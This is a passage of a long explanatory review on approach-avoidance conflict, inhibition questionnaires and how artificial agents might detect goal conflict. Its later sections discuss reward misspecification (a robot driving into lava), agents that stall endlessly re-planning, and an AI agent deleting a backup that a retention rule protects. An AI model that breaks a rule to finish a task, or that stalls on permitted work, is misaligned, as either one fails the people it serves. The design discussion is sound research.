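*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* proposes a compromise in which a Pavlovian fear system has more influence when outcomes are uncertain. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, explain that a running average of recent surprises can measure this uncertainty. As outcomes become more predictable, the fear system loses influence to learned behavior. This could explain why people hesitate less with practice, but it explains the difference between Bach's two groups only if outcomes became predictable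 sooner for the exposed players.

### Do people expect predators to follow rewards?

People could learn from consequences without a mental model of the threat, by repeating whichever delay has recently worked best. In his second experiment, Bach therefore looked for signs of such a model in a task where players were never in danger.

After playing the token game, 20 people stayed in the safe place and tried to press a key when the predator was awake. They had up to six attempts in each round and could earn up to two tokens for a successful press. Tokens still appeared on the screen, but players could not collect them and knew they were irrelevant. The chance that the predator was awake was 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the predator, and did not depend on the tokens.

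Players' presses clustered just after a token appeared, though their timing should not have depended on tokens if players had understood this. A mixture of quick reactions to tokens and randomly timed presses fitted the results best. The estimated share of random presses rose from 35% in the first block to 41% in the second, so feedback only slowly weakened the link between tokens and presses.

These players acted as if a new reward made the predator more likely to be awake, the belief that would make hesitation sensible in the original game. They would also have trouble correcting this belief by playing, because they would have to approach early to find out that waiting doesn't make them safer, and someone who expects early approaches to be dangerous will avoid making them.

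Bach acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that people use this belief when they hesitate. The clusters also have a simpler explanation. Participants had just spent two blocks pressing keys when tokens appeared, and they may have continued out of habit. Any sudden event on the screen might also prompt a press. Adding flashes that had never signaled a reward would show whether people connect the predator with rewards in particular.

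### Hesitation as a difficult choice

Evidence-accumulation models explain hesitation differently, because in these models closely matched options take longer to tell apart. The standard example is the drift diffusion model, which researchers also used to study patients with hippocampal damage. *Computational phenotyping of brain-behavior dynamics underlying approach-avoidance conflict in major depressive disorder* explains that wider limits, which require more evidence before a choice, make choices slower but more consistent when the same offer is repeated.

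In the simplest version, the evidence starts midway between limits at +*a* and −*a*. If *v* is its average speed toward approach, and its random variation has a variance of 1 per second, then:

- chance of approach = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))
- average decision time = (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*av*), or *a*² when *v* is zero

With *a* = 1, the model predicts:

| Speed toward approach, *v* | Chance of approach | Average decision time |
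|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| −1 | 12% | 0.76 s |
| −2 | 2% | 0.48 s |

If *v* is 1 and the limits widen to *a* = 1.5, the chance of approach rises from 88% to 95%, but the average decision takes 1.36 seconds instead of 0.76.

This model predicts that people will hesitate most when approach and avoidance are equally strong. Like the revised theory, it also predicts hesitation between two equally good rewards, whereas Bach's model gives no reason to delay without a threat. And it explains why someone may accept an offer once and reject the same offer later. Bach's model, by contrast, gives a single best delay with no random variation.

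A very dangerous predator would test the two models more clearly. In Bach's model, the more dangerous the predator, the longer people should wait when they do approach. In the simple accumulation model, these rare approaches should be faster than approaches to a moderately dangerous predator, because the choice is no longer close. Bach found no sign of evidence accumulation in the pattern of response times, but the game gave players time to decide in advance. Accumulation may matter more when people first see an offer and have to choose immediately.

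### Planning for the worst

An animal may also hesitate because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Risk-averse planning models often represent this with conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the total probability. A share of 100% gives the ordinary average, and smaller shares represent greater risk aversion.

Suppose a confident approach has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 30. A cautious approach has a 90% chance of gaining 4 and a 10% chance of losing 5. Staying away is worth zero.

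| Share of worst outcomes | Confident approach | Cautious approach | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 3.1 | Confident approach |
| 50% | 2 | 2.2 | Cautious approach |
| 20% | −10 | −0.5 | Stay away |

The three animals could assign the same probabilities and still behave differently. In Bach's model, their behavior would differ only if they had different beliefs about threat and reward or valued the outcomes differently.

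Planning over several steps also predicts retreats. Suppose that in Shen and Dayan's model of mice near a new object, the second, third and fourth steps of a visit add risks of 10%, 20% and 30%. The total risks that a predator notices the mouse are then 10%, 28% and about 50%:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.496

Returning to safety resets the risk, so several short visits can be better than one long one. The mouse also learns from each uneventful visit that longer visits are less dangerous than it thought. The model therefore covers a series of visits, while Bach's covers only one delay before one action.

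Shen and Dayan's fits left open whether a timid mouse expects too much danger or gives bad outcomes too much weight. Giving the mouse more experience could reveal which. With enough safe visits, its expectation of danger should fade, but aversion to risk would still affect its choices wherever some danger remained.

Thinking about bad outcomes in advance may also have a drawback. *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (Gagne and Dayan, 2022) connects risk-averse planning with worry, which it treats as planning that continues while the person is not acting. This resembles the internal search that McNaughton and Gray compare to rumination. Bach's half-second delays don't require this kind of planning or search.

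### When stopping pays

How much an animal gains by stopping to gather information depends on three conditions, which another invented example can separate. An action has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 30, so its average value is 2. Checking reduces the total by 1 but reveals whether the action is safe. An animal that checks can act only when it is safe, for an average of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

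| Situation | Act at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting is safe, checking works, the loss is permanent | 2 | 7 |
| Waiting is dangerous, so checking costs 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Checking reveals nothing | 2 | 1 |
| The animal can undo most of the harm, so the loss is 2 | 7.6 | 7 |

Stopping is better only in the first row. Changing any one of the conditions makes it better to act at once.

Hesitating is a good decision only when waiting is reasonably safe. Bach's exposed players were in conflict like the others, but they were better off moving quickly. A conflict signal alone doesn't show whether the place where an animal stops is safer than the place ahead.

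Hesitating is also worthwhile only if more information is available and could change the decision. People don't necessarily look for more information because they face a conflict. In Loh and colleagues' gambling task, participants could accept an offer, reject it or explore before deciding. They were more conservative when they could lose something by choosing wrongly, but they didn't explore significantly more than in a version without that threat. This fits the idea that people explore according to what they can learn, though with 20 participants the experiment could have missed a small effect of conflict.

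Bach's model is an exception to this condition. If danger fades on its own, waiting can be worthwhile even though the animal learns nothing. The animal should then wait only until the danger has fallen enough, and looking around adds no benefit.

The third condition is that the harm is hard to undo. Mahajan and Seymour point out that some mistakes, such as fatal ones, end any chance of learning from them. If an animal can easily reverse an action, trying it may be the easiest way to get information. A rat that can take one step onto an unfamiliar surface and step back has less reason to stop than one about to jump down from a ledge it can't climb back onto.

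Missed opportunities can also be permanent. In Bach's game, a token that disappears during the delay doesn't come back. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes the same problem in people whose avoidance leads them to give up important parts of their lives. Irreversible harm favors stopping only when it outweighs the permanent losses the delay may cause.

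## Why do some people inhibit more than others, and can it be measured?

When they see a dog, one person may approach it, another may run away and a third may stop to wonder whether it is safe. *The reinforcement sensitivity theory affects questionnaire (RST-AQ)* uses this example to show that people differ in which of the three systems dominates. In revised reinforcement sensitivity theory, each system has a lasting sensitivity, or trait, that affects how strongly the system responds. Anxiety about a particular dog is a momentary state that depends on both the situation and the trait.

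Corr and McNaughton treat a trait as a constant in the equations that relate a situation to behavior. Fearfulness, for instance, multiplies the threat to which the FFFS responds. McNaughton and Corr suggest that natural compounds in the brain, acting on the same receptors as anxiolytics, could make the BIS more or less sensitive.

### Three reasons to stay away

A person may avoid something because of a sensitive FFFS, a sensitive BIS or an insensitive BAS. Suppose, in invented units, that a party full of strangers attracts a person with a strength of 10 and repels them with a strength of 8. If the two tendencies differ by less than 3, the BIS detects a conflict and multiplies avoidance by 1.1 in a typical person, or by 1.5 in someone with a sensitive BIS. The typical person's avoidance rises to 8.8, which is still weaker than approach, so they go. Avoidance rises to 12 in the person with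 a sensitive BIS, so they don't go.

| Person | Approach | Avoidance | Avoidance after any BIS effect | Net tendency | Arousal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10 | 8 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 18.8 | Hesitates, then goes |
| Sensitive FFFS | 10 | 14 | 14 | −4 | 24 | Stays away |
| Sensitive BIS | 10 | 8 | 12 | −2 | 22 | Hesitates, then stays away |
| Insensitive BAS | 4 | 8 | 8 | −4 | 12 | Stays away |

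You can't tell the last three people apart just by noting who came to the party. Measuring arousal would identify the person with the insensitive BAS, who has little interest in the party and isn't agitated about it. If a drug blocked the effect of the BIS, the person with the sensitive BIS would go to the party, because 10 is more than 8, but the other two wouldn't change their decisions.

The sensitivities also interact. At a less intimidating party, the typical person has an avoidance of 6 and no conflict. Someone whose FFFS is 25% more sensitive has an avoidance of 7.5, which is close enough to 10 to cause conflict. This person will hesitate more often than others, and may describe themselves as hesitant, even though their BIS is ordinary.

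Corr and McNaughton add two more sensitivities, to gains and to losses. A person who feels losses unusually strongly may turn down a bet even if all three systems have typical sensitivity.

### The Carver and White scale

Most research on these traits uses the questionnaire that Charles Carver and Teri White published in 1994. It has 13 items for the BAS and seven for the BIS, and people rate how true each one is of them. Carver and White followed the older theory, in which signals of punishment activate the BIS, so they wrote BIS items about how people react to threats. One of these, "I have very few fears compared to my friends", concerns the FFFS in the revised theory.

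Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026) also criticize the BIS scale in *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, pointing out that none of its items describes behavioral inhibition and about 40% describe worry. The scale also shares 80% of its variance with a standard measure of anxiety. A high score is therefore good evidence that someone worries but poor evidence that their behavioral inhibition system responds strongly to conflict.

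Researchers have tried to make the older data usable by scoring the seven items as two scales. In 2008, Heym and colleagues assigned four items to anxiety and three to fear. Espinoza Oyarce and colleagues assigned only two to fear, after analyzing answers from 7,485 adults in and around Canberra, Australia. They were in their early twenties, early forties or early sixties when the study began, and the researchers surveyed them four times over 12 years. The same five factors (anxiety, fear and three aspects of the BAS) fitted the answers of both sexes and all three age groups, and continued to fit over time.

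However, the two fear items are the only ones with reversed wording, where agreement means less fear. Some people tend to agree with any statement they read, which could make these two items form a separate factor regardless of what they measure. The factor's stability doesn't rule this out, because people may react to the wording the same way each time. Espinoza Oyarce and colleagues reply that the anxiety items correlate with responsiveness to reward and the fear items do not, but a habit of agreeing could produce this difference too.

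The study tested whether the questionnaire keeps the same structure over time, not whether people with high BIS scores later develop anxiety disorders.

### Newer questionnaires

Reuter, Cooper and colleagues (2015), in *A new measure for the revised reinforcement sensitivity theory*, wrote 31 new items and gave them to 1,814 German speakers and, in translation, to 299 English speakers. Most participants were students. The BIS items concern indecision and uncertainty, and none mentions feeling anxious. One is about difficulty choosing between "two appealing options", a conflict without threat. A model with separate factors for the BIS, BAS and FFFS fitted the answers reasonably well in both languages.

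The new BIS and FFFS scales each correlated at 0.45 with Carver and White's BIS scale, which supports the complaint that the older scale mixes fear with anxiety. But the two new scales correlated with each other at 0.55, so the new BIS scale correlated more strongly with the measure of fear than with the older BIS scale.

Some of the new items also fit the theory poorly. Three of the four items for freezing describe reactions to unpleasant tasks, such as letting them slip by, which sounds more like procrastination than a response to danger. The German version of one BIS item is about putting off important decisions, while the English version is about weighing the options carefully.

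Questionnaires also differ in how they score aggression. Reuter and colleagues count a willingness to fight as a sign of a less sensitive FFFS, arguing that fearful people rarely let a threat get close enough to force a fight. A questionnaire by Smederevac and colleagues has a separate fight scale, on which people score higher if they hit back when someone hurts them. The same questionnaire's flight scale had a reliability of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect, in *The Mediating Role of Self-Efficacy in the Relationship between Approach Motivational System*, a study of speed skaters and physical education students that used a Polish translation.

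Philip Corr and Andrew Cooper's 2016 questionnaire has a more reliable BIS scale. In *An Interdisciplinary Examination of Stress and Injury Occurrence in Athletes*, a shortened version had a reliability of 0.92 for the BIS and 0.77 for the FFFS. One BIS item describes "constantly chewing it over" when trying to make a decision. High reliability means people answer the items consistently, but someone who ruminates could agree with such items whether or not their BIS is sensitive.

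### Do fear and anxiety separate in people?

The correlation of 0.55 between Reuter and colleagues' BIS and FFFS scales probably understates how closely the two traits go together, because measurement error weakens correlations. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which were 0.78 and 0.75:

0.55 / √(0.78 × 0.75) ≈ 0.72

On this estimate, the underlying traits share about half their variance. Espinoza Oyarce and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between their BIS and fear factors, and factor analysis already corrects for much of the measurement error.

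Leue, Reuter and colleagues (2022), in *Construct validity of questionnaires for the original and revised reinforcement sensitivity theory*, compared several questionnaires in 1,076 German adults. Reuter and colleagues had designed their questionnaire to measure three systems, but a model with two factors fitted it very well. This is a reason to doubt that the questionnaire measures three separate systems, but it isn't decisive, because Leue and colleagues grouped the items before the analysis, and critics say such grouping can hide items that belong elsewhere.

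A strong correlation between the two sensitivities doesn't refute the theory, because fearful people may get into more conflicts, as in the party example, and serotonin and noradrenaline affect both systems. But the theory does need some evidence that the sensitivities can also vary separately.

Reuter and colleagues looked for such evidence in a gene for a receptor of the hormone vasopressin. People with one version of the gene scored higher on both the old and the new BIS scales than people with another version, but not significantly higher on the FFFS scale. The difference on the new BIS scale, which runs from 1 to 4, was only 0.11 points. Finding a significant difference on one scale but not the other also doesn't show that the gene affects the two traits differently. Showing that would require comparing the two effects directly.

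Questionnaires face a more basic problem too. Factor analysis shows how many dimensions people's answers need, but it doesn't fix where the axes lie. McNaughton and Corr give the example of anxiety, which can be a single dimension in one system and a mixture of neuroticism and introversion in another. With equal weights, for simplicity, the conversion is:

- anxiety = (neuroticism + introversion) / √2
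- impulsivity = (neuroticism − introversion) / √2

Someone one unit above average in both neuroticism and introversion would score 1.41 for anxiety and 0 for impulsivity. Both pairs of scores describe this person equally well, so we can't tell from questionnaire answers which pair matches systems in the brain. McNaughton and Corr propose using biological measures to choose between them. The scalp measure of conflict seems to relate mainly to what neuroticism and trait anxiety have in common, which suggests that neither scale alone captures the sensitivity of the BIS.

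### A test of behavior

Markett, Montag and Reuter (2014), who also worked on the 2015 questionnaire, argue in *In favor of behavior* that questionnaires aren't enough, because a good result from a theory-based questionnaire could support either the questionnaire or the theory. They prefer experiments that resemble the original animal tests, and review results from a version of the Joystick Operated Runway Task in which failure led to an unpleasant burst of noise.

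| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| An anxiolytic changes how much people move back and forth between two threats | Confirmed |
| An anti-panic drug doesn't change this movement | Confirmed |
| An anti-panic drug changes how people flee from one threat | Not confirmed |
| A gene variant linked to panic disorder changes how they flee | Confirmed |
| An anxiolytic doesn't change how they flee | Contradicted |

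The strongest support for the theory would be a double dissociation, in which one drug changes only anxiety and another changes only fear. Markett and colleagues conclude that the task has not produced one. The anti-panic drug, citalopram, was also not ideal because it acts on serotonin, and Corr and McNaughton note that general serotonergic drugs treat fear and anxiety disorders equally well.

### Anxiety disorders and rumination

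Corr and McNaughton propose that generalized anxiety disorder is the extreme of BIS sensitivity, and that avoidant personality disorder may be the extreme of FFFS sensitivity. Their best evidence is that anxiolytics relieve the disorders they classify as anxiety, such as social anxiety, but not those they classify as fear, such as simple phobias. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of disorder, but it doesn't show that patients had an unusually sensitive BIS before they became ill.

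The evidence from questionnaires is less specific. In Espinoza Oyarce and colleagues' first survey, people with higher BIS scores had more symptoms of both anxiety and depression, and so did people with higher fear scores. BIS scores correlated most strongly with neuroticism, at 0.57. Neuroticism raises the risk of fear disorders, anxiety disorders and depression, so it could explain much of this pattern. There is therefore good evidence that BIS scores are linked to anxiety, but not that an oversensitive BIS is linked specifically to anxiety disorders.

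Rumination may depend on a trait other than BIS sensitivity. Corr and McNaughton distinguish between noticing a conflict and going over it repeatedly. A person with a sensitive BIS might feel anxious about a job offer, make a decision and then stop thinking about it. Someone who ruminates can't keep the negative thoughts away, and each new worry may restart the conflict. Corr and McNaughton see this failure of control as a risk factor for anxiety disorders, but they also find it in obsessive-compulsive disorder, which anxiolytics don't relieve. Their account is a proposal, and they acknowledge that rumination has not been studied in rats, which provide most of the evidence for the theory.

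### Psychopathy

If an oversensitive BIS makes people anxious, an undersensitive one might make them reckless. Don Fowles suggested in 1980 that a weak BIS underlies psychopathy. In 1995 David Lykken proposed more specifically that the BIS responds too weakly to signals of punishment or missing reward in primary psychopathy. He traced this form of psychopathy to an innate fearless temperament. Poythress, Edens and colleagues report that later researchers usually tested Lykken's idea with the Carver and White scale, so those tests have all of that scale's problems. Gray and McNaughton never accepted that a weak BIS was a key element of psychopathy.

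Dickison and colleagues divide psychopathy into four factors:

- affective traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse
- interpersonal traits, such as manipulation and deceit
- disinhibition, which includes impulsive and antisocial behavior
- boldness, which includes fearlessness and social dominance

The researchers recruited participants in Dunedin, New Zealand, through advertisements for people with characteristics such as impulsivity, criminal convictions or skill at conning others. After exclusions, the sample had 231 people. The researchers compared the four factors with questionnaire scores and the scalp measure of conflict.

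Bolder and more callous people had lower anxiety scores on the rescored Carver and White scale, as expected if they have a weak BIS. But the two sets of questions overlap, since a person who denies having fears and worries will tend to score high on boldness and low on anxiety. The scalp measure doesn't have this overlap, and it did not correlate significantly with any of the four factors.

Dickison and colleagues then ran unplanned analyses in which they divided the participants into thirds. The most disinhibited third had a stronger conflict signal than the others (*p* = 0.02), the opposite of what Fowles's idea predicts. This result needs replication because it was one of many comparisons. They call it unexpected in their abstract but in line with their hypotheses in the discussion.

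These results are evidence against a strong link between psychopathy and a weak BIS, but they don't rule out a weak link. Dickison and colleagues had planned for enough participants to detect a correlation of about 0.2. The scalp measure is also unstable, which makes any real correlation with a lasting trait harder to find.

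## How could an artificial agent detect conflict between its goals?

An artificial agent can't detect conflict if it reduces everything good and bad about an action to one number. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, that number is the total reward it expects. Like the net tendency in Gray and Smith's rule, this total can't distinguish strong conflict from no conflict, since the difference between the hungry rat's 8 and 7.5 is the same as the difference between 0.5 and 0.

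To detect the conflict and respond as the revised theory describes, the agent would need:

- at least two separate evaluations of the same action, such as one of its benefits and one of its harms
- a measure of how strongly these evaluations oppose each other
- a threshold above which the agent stops
- a pause in which it gathers information or asks a person, then evaluates the action again

An agent with a single reward can still learn to check before it acts if checking usually leads to more reward. But it has to learn or calculate when checking is worthwhile, whereas a conflict signal could stop it the first time two strong evaluations oppose each other.

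### Multiplying the strengths of competing responses

The best-known formula for conflict comes from research on attention. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, define conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. They used networks of simple units in which units for incompatible responses inhibit each other, and added one more unit to measure the conflict. It applies a formula that John Hopfield published in 1982 for the "energy" of a network. For two competing units, leaving out a constant factor, the formula is:

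conflict = *w* × *a*₁ × *a*₂

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activations of the two units and *w* is the strength of the inhibition between them. If *w* is 1, activations of 0.8 and 0.75 give a conflict of 0.6, while activations of 0.8 and 0 give none. With more than two responses, the conflict is the sum of the products for all incompatible pairs.

Botvinick's group added this unit to three existing models without changing their settings. In a model of the Stroop task, conflict was highest when a word named a different color from the one it was printed in. In a model of reading, the first two letters of a word produced much more conflict than the whole word, because "FI" activates FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE at once. None of these words is harmful or wrong, so the formula also covers choices between equally good options.

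In Gray and McNaughton's theory, conflict stops the current task and starts a search for information, whereas in Botvinick and colleagues' account it strengthens attention to the task. Their models also measure conflict between responses rather than goals, and McNaughton and Gray assign response conflict to other circuits. An agent could still use the formula by applying it to goals and pausing when the result is high.

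In 1957 and 1960, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that a measure of conflict should rise with the number and strength of the competing responses and be greatest when they are equally strong. His own measure multiplied entropy by the average activation. Multiplying by the average accounts for how much is at stake, which entropy alone does not measure. For tendencies of 8 and 7.5, the entropy is almost exactly 1 bit and the average is 7.75, so the conflict is about 7.7. For tendencies of 0.5 and 0.4, which are almost as evenly matched, the conflict is only about 0.45.

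Botvinick and colleagues preferred Hopfield's formula because it uses activations directly, whereas entropy requires converting them into probabilities.

### Comparing benefit with harm

Many reinforcement-learning agents have a critic, a component that estimates future reward. A designer could instead train two critics, one to predict only the benefits of an action and the other only its harms. If *B* and *H* are the sizes of the two predictions, a simple measure is:

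conflict = min(*B*, *H*)

The smaller number is large only when both numbers are. The table compares this measure with the product, using *w* = 1.

| Benefit *B* | Harm *H* | Net value | Product | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 17 | 60 | 3 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 150 | 7.5 |

Both measures distinguish the first two rows, which have the same net value. But the product wrongly gives the easy decision in the third row the same score as the rat's difficult one. This is less of a problem in Botvinick's networks, because the stronger response soon suppresses the weaker one.

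The fourth row is a problem for both measures because the benefit is far larger than the harm, but the smaller number is still 7.5. The agent therefore also needs to check that the two predictions are close. It could pause only if min(*B*, *H*) is above 5 and *B* and *H* differ by less than 2. Only the first row meets both conditions. This is another form of Gray and Smith's requirement that the sum be large and the difference small.

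Two critics work only if they use the same scale. If the harm critic underestimates every harm by half, it will predict 3.75 instead of 7.5 in the first row, and the agent will go ahead without pausing. This error is realistic because serious harms should be rare in training, so the harm critic has fewer examples to learn from.

The measure also needs an adjustment for conflict between two rewards. If two levers each bring a reward of 10, pressing either one does no direct harm, so the conflict would be zero. The designer could count the reward the agent gives up as a harm, so that pressing the left lever would have a benefit of 10 and a harm of 10.

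### Disagreement about what the designer wanted

An agent can also be unsure what its goals are. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. She prefers the robot to stay off the grass but doesn't think of lava, so her function doesn't assign lava a sensible reward. A robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into lava.

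Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence of what she wanted in the environment she had in mind. The robot considers many candidate reward functions and gives each one a probability:

P(*w* | Alice's function) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(*β* × *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *w* is a candidate's list of weights for features such as grass and lava, and P(*w*) is its probability before the robot considers Alice's choice. *φ* lists how much of each feature the robot meets, on average, when it follows Alice's function in the training environment. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives *w*·*φ*, the value of that behavior under the candidate's weights. *β* represents how good a designer Alice is. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every function she could have written.

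Suppose Alice could have written only two functions, one that sends the robot along dirt and one that sends it across three squares of grass. She wrote the first. A candidate that dislikes grass values the dirt route at 10 and the grass route at 7, while a candidate that likes grass values them at 10 and 13. If *β* is 1, the chance that Alice would have written the first function is:

- if she dislikes grass: e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁷) ≈ 0.95
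- if she likes grass: e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e¹³) ≈ 0.05

If the two candidates were equally likely to begin with, the robot should now be 95% sure that Alice dislikes grass. But neither route contains lava, so candidates that differ only about lava explain her choice equally well, and the robot has learned nothing about how she feels about lava.

Now suppose the robot meets lava. The direct route crosses one square of it and is otherwise worth 8, while a detour is worth 6. Three candidates, each with a probability of one third, value the lava at −10, 0 and +10. Disagreement can be measured by the standard deviation, where *V* is the value of a route to each candidate and *V̄* is the average:

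disagreement = √(Σ P(*w*) × (*V* − *V̄*)²)

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Disagreement | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 8.2 | −2 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A robot that maximizes average reward crosses the lava, while one that maximizes worst-case reward takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later version of the method, describes other ways to be cautious, such as having the planner favor low variance or compare each state with a reference point.

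Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid called Lavaland and reported that it substantially outperformed taking the reward literally. In the harder tests, the designer had not given the robot a lava detector, so it had to work from raw observations. They also describe squares that one sensor reads as grass and another reads as the target. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot can't tell which one the designer meant it to trust, and it goes to a target on which both agree.

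The robot's caution depends on which candidate reward functions it considers. The only assumption *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes about the true reward function is that the robot starts with probabilities for the candidates and can update them. If all the candidates gave lava a value of zero, they would agree about the direct route and the robot would take it.

This method measures uncertainty about goals, not conflict between known goals. If every candidate assigns an action a benefit of 8 and a harm of 7.5, the action's net value is 0.5 under all of them and the disagreement is zero. A robot in the position of Miller's rat would therefore detect no conflict. The method responds to lava because Alice's training environment didn't include it, so the signal is closer to novelty than to conflict. The planner in Lavaland also weighs risk instead of pausing, although Hadfield-Menell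 and colleagues mention that the robot could use the uncertainty to ask for help, which would involve a pause.

### Agents that draw on this psychology

Soar, an early system that Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom presented in 1987 as a general architecture for problem solving, detects conflict and changes what it does in response. As Botvinick and colleagues describe it, Soar chooses actions by applying rules, and when it selects incompatible rules at the same time, it reaches an impasse and starts a problem-solving procedure. An impasse shows that the rules are incompatible, but it doesn't measure how much is at stake.

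In *Modeling Personality and Individual Differences*, Fua, Revelle and Ortony draw directly on Gray and McNaughton's revised theory. Their model centers on approach, avoidance and conflict, with conflict as a separate component. However, it is meant to explain how individuals differ, not to determine when a machine should stop.

Girard, Filliat and colleagues designed a simulated animal based on the rat in *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*. It has to find energy to survive, and its motivation to look for food rises as its energy runs down. A separate, constant fear variable makes it avoid dangerous areas. In one test, the shortest path to a resource crosses a dangerous area, while a longer path is safe.

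This agent has the separate evaluations that a conflict detector needs, but it doesn't measure how strongly they oppose each other. Its model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that help select actions, gives a strength to each of 36 directions. The agent then moves in a weighted average of the directions whose strength is above a threshold. The model can also stop the agent from moving when another activity, such as eating, is selected, but not in response to a conflict between hunger and fear.

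In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a fear signal for dangers it had never experienced. In their simulated sidewalk, a fatal mistake ended the run without any penalty, so the agent could learn little about danger from ordinary reward. The researchers stored short sequences of images showing dangerous behavior, and the agent received an internal penalty when its recent views resembled one of them.

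The effects of changing the threshold for fear have been compared with generalized anxiety disorder. In Gray and McNaughton's revised theory, though, the fear signal belongs to the fight-flight-freeze system because it depends on the threat alone, so the penalty is the same whether or not a reward lies ahead.

### The lava-lined corridor

A 2026 experiment gives an agent a choice much like the rodent tests. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed a valuable goal at the end of a corridor lined with lava. A second goal, worth only 0.15 times as much, was equally far away along an open route. To imitate anxiety, Prasad subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever lava was in view:

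penalty per step = *c* × (threats in view / all threats)

Suppose the valuable goal is worth 1 and the agent spends ten steps in the corridor with half the lava in view. If *c* is 0.1, the penalties total 0.5, so the valuable goal is worth 0.5, which is more than the safe one. If *c* is 0.2, the penalties total 1 and the agent should choose the safe goal.

The trained agents behaved much like this. Without the penalty, the same type of agent chose the risky goal 53% of the time, which is a fairer baseline than the standard agent's 73%. As Prasad increased the penalty, the rate fell from 43% to 20%, 10% and finally 0%. The smallest penalty had no clear effect, since its 43% had a margin of error of 18 percentage points, but the larger penalties did. When Prasad shuffled the penalties so that they no longer coincided with visible lava, the agents stopped avoiding the corridor.

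This agent weighs risk and doesn't detect conflict. The penalty and the value of the goal enter a single sum, and the main measure is which goal the agent reaches, not whether it hesitates first. The agent does calculate how certain it is about its next action, with *H* as the entropy:

certainty = 1 / (1 + *H*)

If the agent is equally likely to turn left or move forward, the entropy *H* is 0.69 nats and certainty is 0.59. The certainty value is close to a conflict signal, but it goes to the critic and doesn't trigger a pause. It also depends on movements rather than goals, so it can fall when two routes to the same goal are equally good.

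In the first of two failed attempts to imitate compulsive checking, Prasad penalized agents for low certainty. This made them check less, because the penalty rewarded decisiveness. Subtracting a conflict signal from an agent's reward might similarly teach it to reduce the signal by deciding quickly. Using the signal to control a separate pause would avoid this incentive.

Prasad then gave the agents a fixed bonus each time they returned to a checkpoint. They ignored a small bonus, but a larger one made them check endlessly. Prasad solved this by halving the bonus with each visit. An agent that earns a reward for pausing would probably need a similar limit.

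The agents also kept avoiding the risky goal after Prasad removed the penalty and continued training. They chose it only 20% of the time because they rarely entered the corridor and so had little chance to learn that doing so was worthwhile. Temporarily penalizing the safe route raised that rate to 93%.

### Pausing at every close choice

An agent that stops when it detects a close choice can still behave badly. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, catalogues neurosis-like failures in planning agents. In one example, a robot pauses to re-evaluate whenever its ratings of its two best routes differ by less than 2%. Small changes in its sensor readings keep the ratings that close, so it continues to plan and never moves.

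Of the agents described here, this robot comes closest to detecting conflict and stopping, but its detector doesn't measure how much harm a wrong choice would do. Both routes lead to the same place, and the worse one is less than 2% worse. The product formula would have the same fault, because two equally attractive routes would score high. The robot's pause is also useless, because evaluating the routes again provides no information that could settle the choice.

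Howard describes another robot with two planners. The short-range planner allows the robot to cross a slightly risky strip of ground, while the long-range planner recommends a detour. The robot therefore has two separate evaluations of the same step. Howard measures the conflict between them by how often and for how long the planners disagree. Proposed remedies include giving more weight to the planner with higher confidence or letting one planner veto the other. These resolve the disagreement without having the robot pause to gather information.

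An agent can move back and forth without having detected a conflict. In Howard's simplest example, a robot always moves to the neighboring square with the lowest fear value. Square A has a value of 0.1, its neighbor B has 0.3, and all the other neighbors have higher values. The robot therefore moves between A and B forever, even though it has no reward to approach and no conflict detector.

To stop such switching, Howard recommends committing to a plan for a few steps and changing it only for a large enough improvement:

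change plans if current cost − new cost > *m*

With a margin *m* of 3, a robot on a route that costs 100 would ignore an alternative that costs 99 but switch to one that costs 95. Howard's examples of these failures are small constructed grids, so they show how the failures can arise but not how common they are in working robots.

The same principle could end a pause. The agent would re-evaluate only when it received new information, and after a fixed number of attempts it would commit to the safer option or hand the decision to a person.

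## Should an agent pause at conflict rather than at novelty?

Suppose a person asks an AI agent to free disk space on a company's server. The agent has deleted thousands of old backups before. Another old backup takes up much of the disk, but a retention rule requires the company to keep it for seven years. Deleting it would serve the task but break the rule, so an agent that pauses at conflict should stop. An agent that pauses at novelty has no reason to stop, because this kind of file is familiar.

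Next, the agent finds a cache of temporary data in an unfamiliar format. The cache is harmless to delete. An agent that pauses at novelty would stop and ask, while one that pauses at conflict would delete it.

| File | Conflict trigger | Novelty trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cache | Deletes | Deletes |
| Familiar backup under the retention rule | Pauses | Deletes |
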